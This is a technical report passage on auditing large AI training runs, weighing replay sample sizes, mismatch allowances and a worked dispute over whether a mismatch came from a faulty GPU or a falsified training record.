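| 100,000 | 5.1 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A verifier could reasonably treat a mismatch as unusual at 1,024 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs without continuous checks, a perfect match in all 100 segments would be more surprising than a few mismatches. The verifier could reduce the number of mismatches by replaying fewer segments, but would then be less likely to find a false segment.

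### How many segments to replay

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested how well random replays catch a dishonest trainer. In its system, one scientist trains a small neural network and commits to its checkpoints. A second scientist looks for anomalies in the gradient statistics and replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments. If any replay fails, the system rejects the whole run.

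The verifier replays segments of its own training run to decide how much ordinary numerical variation to allow. For each segment, it divides the distance between the two sets of final weights by the distance the weights moved during the replay. The tolerance is ten times the largest of these ratios, or 0.0001 if that is higher.

On an image classifier whose calculations were not fully deterministic, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the recorded weights could differ from the replayed ones by 84 percent of the distance the weights moved during the segment and still pass. Even so, verifiers wrongly rejected 3 percent of the classifier's honest runs, because some had measured too little variation in their own runs.

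Whether the audit flags a hardware fault would depend on which of these tolerances it uses. Suppose a fault changes one step's update by 5 percent, about as much as the worst gradient error on Amazon's faulty servers. If the other 49 steps move the weights equally far, the fault shifts the weights by 0.1 to 0.7 percent of the segment's total movement, depending on how closely the steps agree in direction. That would exceed the minimum tolerance of 0.01 percent, unless later training shrank the difference, but would easily pass at 5 percent or more.

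The researchers tested three kinds of network with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. Some dishonest trainers reversed the signs of gradients or used corrupted training data. Others fabricated part of the run by skipping the training and submitting an old checkpoint. The system rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, because these attacks affected every segment. The trainers who fabricated part of the run copied their statistics from real training, so only the replays could catch them.

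If a share $s$ of the segments is fabricated and the verifier replays $k$ segments at random, the chance that the trainer passes is at most

$$(1-s)^k.$$

With 10 percent of segments fabricated and ten replays, the formula gives a pass rate of 35 percent. In the experiments, between 31 and 49 percent of runs passed, depending on the network. The image classifier had the highest rate, with 22 of 45 runs passing. In 21 of those, the verifier had not drawn any fabricated segment. In the other, it drew a segment in which the trainer had completed 35 of the 50 steps, and the measured difference was 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes that every fabricated segment fails when replayed.

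To catch 95 percent of runs with 10 percent fabricated, the verifier needs

$$0.9^k \leq 0.05, \qquad k \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4,$$

or 29 segments. The trainer must not learn which segments the verifier will replay before committing to the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier announces its choices during training, the trainer can safely fabricate everything after the last one.

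The experiments used tiny models and did not include trainers who design forgeries to pass a replay. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but replaying 29 one-hour segments in the 16,384-GPU example would take about 475,000 GPU-hours.

### The price of excusing one mismatch

At ByteDance's rate, 29 replays give an honest trainer in the example a 22 percent chance of a mismatch, or 39 percent with faults on both sides. A verifier might try to protect honest trainers by excusing one mismatch in every audit. A dishonest trainer then passes if the sample contains either no fabricated segment or exactly one:

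$$(1-s)^k + k\,s\,(1-s)^{k-1}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $k = 29$, this is 0.047 + 0.152 ≈ 0.20. Excusing one mismatch lets 20 percent of these runs pass instead of 5 percent. To catch 95 percent again, the verifier has to replay 46 segments, 59 percent more than before.

| Segments replayed | Mismatches excused | Runs with 10% fabricated that pass | Honest runs that fail, trainer's faults only | Honest runs that fail, faults on both sides |
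|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 29 | 1 | 20% | 3% | 9% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 6% | 18% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| 100 | 0 | Under 0.01% | 57% | 81% |

This table applies only when faults are independent, the verifier knows their rate, and a dishonest trainer fabricates 10 percent of the run. Under those conditions, the verifier could replay more segments and excuse more mismatches. A verifier that excuses two mismatches in 61 segments rejects far fewer honest runs than one that excuses none in 29, and it catches the same share of fabricated runs.

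A careful cheater would fabricate less. If 1 percent of the segments are false, about 37 percent of such runs pass an audit of 100 segments when the verifier excuses no mismatches, and 74 percent pass when it excuses one. In the example, 1 percent is 13 hours on the whole cluster, or more than 200,000 GPU-hours that the trainer could have used for something else. If the trainer falsifies only one segment, that segment alone cannot push the number of mismatches above an allowance of one, even if the verifier replays the entire run.

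The allowance may also be too small for an honest trainer with a defective GPU. If the GPU makes an error once a day, the trainer has a 57 percent chance of failing an audit of 46 segments even with one mismatch excused. To protect this trainer, the verifier would have to excuse more mismatches, which would also help dishonest trainers.

Shorter segments would reduce false alarms without excusing any mismatch. For a given share of fabricated segments, the chance of catching at least one depends on how many segments the verifier replays, while the chance of encountering a hardware fault depends on the GPU-hours. With ten-minute segments, 29 replays would still catch 95 percent of runs in which 10 percent of segments were fabricated, but the honest trainer's chance of a mismatch would fall from 22 to 4 percent. However, the trainer would have to commit to six times as many checkpoints, and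 a GPU that made errors constantly would still cause most replays to fail.

A verifier needs to investigate each mismatch, because treating every one as proof of cheating would mean rejecting many honest trainers, and automatically excusing a fixed number would let dishonest trainers cheat within that allowance. In the example with faults on both sides, the 100 replays produce fewer than two mismatches on average, so repeating each disputed segment on other machines would add less than 2 percent to the audit's computation. This would identify most of the mismatches caused by the verifier's own hardware, and the trainer would have to account for the rest.

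## A worked dispute: faulty chip or dishonest trainer

Suppose a verifier replays 100 one-hour segments from a run on 16,384 GPUs. Of these replays, 99 match the record bit for bit, but the replay of segment 612 doesn't, and the trainer blames a faulty GPU. Comparing the recorded and replayed checkpoints can't show whether this is true, so the verifier investigates in five steps. It repeats the replay on other machines, looks for the point where the record first departs from the replay, examines the wrong values, retests the GPU that produced them, and checks the rest of the run for related errors.

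This run is fictional. The trainer keeps 128 copies of the model and splits each copy into 16 pipeline stages of eight GPUs. A training step takes ten seconds, so each one-hour segment contains 360 steps.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that "a hash mismatch proves nothing" if a re-execution can't reproduce a result bit for bit. Here the verifier has reproduced 99 segments exactly, so its chips, software and settings must be right for most of the run. They could still be wrong for segment 612 if something changed during that hour, so the verifier should first check the log for a failed network card or a group of GPUs that dropped out. Either could change the order in which the machines add their numbers. Suppose the verifier finds no such event.

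### Step 1: repeat the replay on other machines

The verifier reruns segment 612 on a different set of GPUs.

| Second replay | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Matches the trainer's record | The verifier's first GPUs made an error, and the record is sound |
| Matches the verifier's first replay | The record is wrong because of a fault, a software bug or a false entry |
| Matches neither | Something still varies between runs, or a second fault has occurred |

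Two unrelated hardware faults would hardly ever produce the same wrong checkpoint, so one extra replay usually settles whether the verifier's own hardware was to blame. It may not if all the verifier's machines share a defect, such as a design flaw or a bad library. Using GPUs from another production batch reduces the risk of a shared hardware flaw but not of a shared bad library.

ByteDance already does something similar when two replicas disagree, although there one company owns all the machines. In a dispute, the machines also need to be independent of the trainer. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) corrupted a matrix product in the same way on four witnesses that otherwise gave identical results, and the four still agreed. Agreement among several machines under the trainer's control is therefore weak evidence that a result is right.

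If neither side trusts the other's GPUs, a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts the correct GPU result could serve as a reference. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, March 2026) presents one for matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in circuits called Tensor Cores, and NVIDIA doesn't fully document how these circuits round and add. The researchers worked this out by giving the Tensor Cores matrices that each tested one property.

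For example, they tested how many digits the circuits keep by adding a tiny third product to two products, 1 and −1, that cancel out. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, a third product of $2^{-24}$ appeared in the result, but $2^{-25}$ was lost. Other tests showed that, for each output number, Ampere adds the running total and the first eight of 16 products, then adds the other eight. The newer Hopper generation adds the running total and all 16 products together.

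Healthy chips can therefore give different results. Suppose the first two products are 1 and −1, the ninth is $2^{-28}$, and the rest are zero. Under the rules Badash and colleagues recovered, Ampere first computes 1 − 1 = 0 and then adds the ninth product, giving $2^{-28}$. Hopper lines up all the products with the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't fit, so it returns 0. A referee who used the Ampere rules to check a Hopper GPU would mistake the correct 0 for a fault.

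The CPU program reproduced all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices, as well as products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model, and it doesn't cover attention. It can't replay segment 612, but it could check a single disputed matrix product once the verifier has found one. Cankaya's emulator also covers attention, but only in the forward pass. CPUs can also miscalculate, so the referee should run either program on two different processors.

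In this example, the second replay matches the first. The verifier's hardware was sound, and the trainer has to explain the record.

### Step 2: find where the record first departs

By the end of segment 612, nearly every weight differs between the two checkpoints, so comparing them gives little indication of where the problem began. Suppose the trainer had also logged a hash of every pipeline stage's output for each copy of the model, in both the forward and the backward pass, and committed to this log during training. At 4,096 hashes per training step and 32 bytes per hash, the log for the whole 54-day run would be about 61 gigabytes, far smaller than one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights. Computing the hashes would take some time, but similar hashing in ByteDance's SDCHunter added less than 4 percent.

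The verifier computes the same hashes in its replay and compares them with the log:

| Part of the run | Hashes |
|---|---|
| All copies, up to training step 220,086 | Match |
| Training step 220,087, copy 57, forward pass, stages 1 to 8 | Match |
| Training step 220,087, copy 57, forward pass, stages 9 to 16 | Differ |
| Training step 220,087, copy 57, backward pass | Differ |
| Training step 220,087, the other 127 copies | Match |
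| All copies, from training step 220,088 | Differ |

Stage 9 of copy 57 received the right input and produced the wrong output. The error reached the other copies when they combined their gradients at the end of the training step. A hardware fault would normally produce this pattern.

Most kinds of false record would look different. If the trainer had replaced the whole batch, all 128 copies would differ from stage 1. If it had skipped some training steps, every copy would immediately continue with the wrong weights. Undeclared code would usually affect every GPU that ran it. Cankaya measured the effect of a software change in a finished model. Replacing version 11.8 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, with version 12.1 changed internal values by 1 to 5 percent, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them.

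Some cases remain ambiguous. A race condition, like a hardware fault, can begin on a single GPU, as ByteDance found. If the trainer slipped one undeclared text into copy 57's share of the batch, only that copy would differ at first, but the difference would begin at stage 1, where the text enters the model. A hardware fault in stage 1 would therefore be much harder to distinguish from an undeclared text than the fault in this example.

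The trainer has to log the hashes during the original run. If it reran the segment later with more detailed logging and the fault didn't recur, the new log would contain only correct values. The dispute protocol in *Verde* can end at the wrong training step for the same reason. A dishonest trainer who wrote the log after learning which segment had failed could also make the error appear to start anywhere.

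In this example, the hashes narrow the search to eight GPUs. More frequent hashes could identify the GPU and the operator, but the overhead rises steeply. Zheng and colleagues report coverage of 5.65 percent for hashes taken where GPUs communicate and 73.8 percent for hashes taken after every kernel.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar log for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records hashes and values at the boundaries between blocks of the computation. The customer can recompute any block from the values at its boundary, and can check many blocks at once because each check is independent. In this dispute, the method would let the verifier recompute stage 9 on eight GPUs without running the other 16,376. However, the method accepts small numerical differences, so a small hardware error could pass.

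ByteDance routinely traces faults to the first wrong result by comparing reruns with each other. The method could also work for comparing a rerun with hashes committed during the original run, but this is an inference from ByteDance's practice.

### Step 3: examine the wrong values

The hash for stage 9 shows that the trainer recorded something other than the correct output. It doesn't show that a GPU produced a wrong output, because a dishonest trainer could have entered any string. To learn more, the verifier needs the wrong output values themselves.

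The trainer will usually have discarded the intermediate values, because storing all of them is impractical for a large run. They are available only if a monitoring system such as AEGIS saved them or if the GPU makes the same error again in a later test.

A checkpoint saved immediately after the disputed training step would also help. Many optimizers keep a running average $m$ of the gradients $g$, which they update at each training step $t$ by

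$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t.$$

The trainer and the verifier have the same $m_{t-1}$, because their runs matched until then. If primes mark the trainer's values, then

$$m'_t - m_t = (1-\beta)(g'_t - g_t).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, multiplying the difference between the two averages by ten gives the error in the gradient, apart from rounding. This method is only an inference from the update rule. It doesn't work for segment 612 because the closing checkpoint comes 233 training steps after the error, and by then later differences have mixed with the original one.

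If the wrong output survives, the verifier can compare it with known hardware faults. A defect in one circuit tends to corrupt elements at regular positions, as on the faulty ByteDance GPU whose errors came from a single execution unit. An undeclared text would change whole rows of numbers for its tokens, and there is no reason to expect these changes to follow the chip's layout.

A match with a known pattern supports the trainer, but it isn't conclusive. GPU programs also divide matrices into blocks, so a software bug can produce regular errors too, and a dishonest trainer could imitate a published pattern. An unfamiliar pattern is even less informative, because the simulations by Tung and colleagues covered only one GPU with signals stuck at 0 or 1, and Lei and colleagues published a detailed map of the errors from only one defective GPU.

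### Step 4: retest the GPU

The next test is to run the disputed work again on the trainer's GPU. If a defect corrupts a share $p$ of the repeats and the repeats are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all give the correct result is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, the verifier needs

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the inequality reverses when we divide. The table shows how long the repeats take if each is a full ten-second training step or a one-millisecond kernel.

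| Occurrence rate | Repeats needed | Training steps | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 3.5 days | 30 seconds |
| 0.000001% | About 300 million | 95 years | 3.5 days |

ByteDance's defective GPUs covered this entire range. If a GPU passes 30,000 repeats, the verifier can rule out an occurrence rate above 0.01 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the true rate may be thousands of times lower. Failing to reproduce the error proves little, because a healthy GPU and one with a rare defect will both usually pass.

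Testing a single kernel is much faster than testing a full training step, but the error rates of the two tests aren't interchangeable. A training step runs the same kernel many times and may heat the chip in a way that a short test does not. On one of ByteDance's defective GPUs, only one of 50 small training runs showed a visible error in the loss. If that is the true rate, the verifier would need 149 complete runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error.

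Repeats are not always independent, either. Real faults can come in bursts or disappear for a month after a reboot, so the formula may give too low a number. The verifier should test the GPU in its original server, with the original data, before anyone reboots it. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the workload that triggered the alarm, because passing a stress test of fixed length does not reliably show that a GPU is healthy.

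Standard diagnostics can also identify the wrong device. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, hardware tools identified the right GPU in 60 percent of cases and SDCHunter in 100 percent. These percentages seem to cover only the faults that each method detected.

If the GPU does fail, it is defective, but the defect may have nothing to do with segment 612. At Meta's estimate of one fault per thousand devices, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain about 16 defective ones, so a trainer who could search the whole cluster for a defective GPU to blame would probably find one. Among the eight GPUs identified from the log, the chance of finding a defective one by coincidence is 0.8 percent. The trainer should therefore have to identify the suspect GPUs from the log before any are tested.

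The strongest evidence would be a retest that produces the same wrong output as the original run, with a hash that matches the one in the committed log. That would link the defect directly to the mismatch. A retest won't always reproduce the output, because a defective GPU may produce several different wrong results from the same input.

### Step 5: look across the run

A lasting fault stays with its GPU, so the verifier can use the log to find other segments the suspect GPU worked on and replay only that GPU's share of them. If the trainer later moved the GPU to another pipeline stage, the errors should have moved with it. Later segments are the best place to look, because ByteDance found that a defective GPU's error rate typically rises once errors begin.

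Mismatches in a false record should depend on the run's content rather than on which GPUs were used. They might appear whenever the run reaches a certain dataset, or during hours when the trainer wanted the GPUs for other work. Some software bugs also depend on content, because they occur only with rare inputs. Rerunning the same input on healthy GPUs can help distinguish these bugs from hardware faults, since only a bug should eventually recur.

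Suppose the verifier finds a second mismatch. With 128 copies and 16 stages, it could begin in any of 2,048 places. If the two errors were unrelated, the chance that both began in the same place would be one in 2,048. Two errors beginning in the same place would therefore suggest a common cause, but a dishonest trainer could also have chosen the same place twice.

This step is mostly inference. It relies on ByteDance's finding that errors recur on the same devices, and none of the audit protocols uses it. It is also of little use for an error that happened only once.

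It requires the trainer to keep more records than some protocols do. In the system by Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer deletes every segment not drawn for checking, so it never has to store more than one pass through the data plus the segments already drawn. But after a mismatch, the verifier couldn't replay the suspect GPU's work in any of the deleted segments. As a compromise, the trainer could keep all the hashes and a wider selection of checkpoints until the audit ends.

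Baker and colleagues also suggest tests that need little compute and cover every segment. One candidate checks that most gradients in the run are not too similar to each other. Such tests could show whether unusual training coincides with particular data, but they are unlikely to detect one small hardware error.

### Combining the evidence

Each finding changes how likely a hardware fault is compared with a false record. Suppose the verifier considers the two equally likely before the investigation. The GPU then passes 30,000 repeats, and the verifier finds no errors in the GPU's share of 20 other segments. The probabilities in this table are invented.

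| Finding | If a GPU failed | If the record is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error begins in one stage of one copy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| The GPU passes 30,000 repeats | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| The GPU's other segments match | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

By Bayes' rule, the verifier multiplies the initial odds by these ratios:

$$1 \times 9 \times 0.51 \times 0.67 \approx 3.$$

The odds are now three to one in favor of a hardware fault, which leaves a 25 percent chance of cheating. That is far too low for one government to accuse another, but too high to drop the case.

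A retest that reproduced the error would be much stronger evidence than the one that did not. Suppose a GPU that caused the error has a 50 percent chance of failing again within 30,000 repeats. If the record is false, the chance of seeing a failure is about 1 percent, because one of the suspect GPUs might happen to be defective. A failure would then be 50 times as likely if a GPU caused the error as if the record is false. Combined with the location of the error, this gives odds of 450 to one in favor of a faulty chip.

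The result also depends on what the verifier believes about the trainer. If the verifier initially thought a false record was ten times as likely as a fault, the same three findings would leave only a 23 percent chance of a fault. If the trainer knew how to make a false record look local, the location would no longer count in the trainer's favor, and the chance of a fault would be 25 percent, starting from equal odds.

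Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent, which isn't quite true. A defect that almost never causes errors would explain both the clean retest and the clean segments. Counting them as a single finding raises the chance of a fault from 75 to 82 percent. The example also leaves out software bugs, which the verifier would have to consider as a third explanation.

### What a claim of hardware failure should include

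An honest trainer can prepare for a dispute by collecting evidence during the run. The verifier needs to know which physical GPU did each part of the work, so the trainer should commit to a list that links each position in the cluster to a device, and update the list whenever a GPU moves.

A GPU's behavior is not enough to identify it. Alpay and Başaran got identical matrix products from two cards of the same model, although the cards' speeds differed by 2.2 to 2.6 percent. On another GPU, they tested a signature based on rounding errors and memory speed, and accepted readings within 10 percent of each other. A tolerance that wide might not distinguish two cards of the same model, and performance can change with temperature and age. Alpay and Başaran regard a matching signature only as a sign that two records came from the same kind of device.

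A secret key built into the chip would identify it more reliably. The chip could use the key to sign a statement about itself, a process called attestation. Su and colleagues call this "an important but incomplete trust boundary", because attacks on the hardware or the host computer may still get around it. A valid signature also wouldn't show that the chip's arithmetic was correct.

The trainer should keep the suspect GPU and document who has handled it. If the GPU has already gone back to the manufacturer, no other device can take its place. Alpay and Başaran tried to reproduce the records of a retired GPU on a GPU with a different architecture. They recovered all the rounding-error measurements but none of the speeds, which depended on the original card. A defect is also specific to one card, so it can't be reproduced once that card is gone.

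Anyone who controls a GPU's voltage or power limits may be able to make a healthy chip miscalculate. Alpay and Başaran were ordinary cloud customers without access to these settings, and could not do this. They put a GPU under heavy load for 14 minutes at up to 80 °C and found no errors in the 139,264 products they checked. A trainer who owns the hardware does have access, so the verifier should control the settings during a retest.

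Earlier test results also matter, including those the GPU passed. They are more credible if the trainer records them in a log where each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Nobody can then insert a failed test into last month's records without changing every later hash, though the trainer could still have recorded a false result at the time.

Logs of passed checksums are less convincing. Alpay and Başaran showed that someone who knows a checksum's random numbers in advance can hide a change as large as half the result. They propose deriving the numbers from a hash of the result, so nobody can know them before the result is final. The ordinary row sum in AEGIS always uses a column of ones, so it can't rule out deliberate changes, though it is well suited to catching accidents.

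### Repeated and false claims

A trainer's claim that a chip was faulty is more credible if the trainer makes it before the verifier chooses which segments to replay. An honest trainer who checks its arithmetic will have reported most faults by then and repeated the affected work. A trainer who reports no faults until a replay fails has less evidence on its side, although its checks may have missed one.

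A second unexplained mismatch should count more than the first. In the worked audit, an honest trainer with continuous checks had about a 1 in 20 chance of a mismatch. If mismatches occur independently, the chance of two or more is only about 1 in 800, although both figures are probably too low.

A defective GPU can cause several mismatches, but they should all trace back to that device. If a trainer blames several different GPUs and none of them fails a retest, the explanation is much harder to believe. The verifier should count these claims across all of the trainer's audits, since a dishonest trainer could reuse the excuse if the count restarted each time. It should also adjust for the trainer's total GPU-hours, so that large honest trainers don't lose credibility for running more hardware.

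None of the five steps can rule out a small deliberate change to one GPU's work in a single training step. The change could begin where a hardware fault might, the GPU would pass its retest, as many defective GPUs do, and there might be nothing similar elsewhere in the run. The verifier can make it risky to repeat such changes, but it can't prove that an isolated one was an accident. How much a trainer could gain from a few of them is an open question.

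### What the investigation costs an honest trainer

The second replay of segment 612 takes another 16,384 GPU-hours, only 1 percent of the total for the verifier's 100 original replays. But hashing uses some of the trainer's compute throughout the run, and the trainer may lose the use of a server for days during the retest.

An automatic penalty could do far more harm. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a protocol for privacy-protected training in which a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor shielded from the machine's owner, repeats a few randomly chosen training steps. If a repeated result differs from the original by more than the tolerance, the protocol ends the training. This prevents an error from spreading, but an honest trainer could lose the whole run because of a single faulty GPU. Letting the trainer appeal would be fairer while the cause is uncertain.

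Replay also raises a confidentiality problem, because the verifier needs the weights and the training data. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the customer's checks run inside a trusted execution environment, so the provider doesn't have to hand over its model openly. States could use the jointly secured cluster that Baker and colleagues propose. Either arrangement would also have to protect the intermediate values from Step 2, which might reveal information about the weights or the data.

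Hardware records are also sensitive, since a competitor could learn from them how large a cluster is and how often its GPUs fail. A Merkle tree would let the trainer disclose only part of them. Alpay and Başaran use one to prove any of 70 entries with seven hashes. With one entry for each of the 16,384 GPUs, 14 hashes would prove the history of the suspect GPU without revealing the others. The trainer would need to mix a random value into each entry, because otherwise the verifier could guess short entries such as "passed" and check the guesses against the hashes.

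ByteDance's experience shows that the technical parts of Steps 1, 2 and 4 can work in a large cluster, at least when the operator wants to find the fault. The studies did not test those parts on a trainer who was trying to mislead the investigators.
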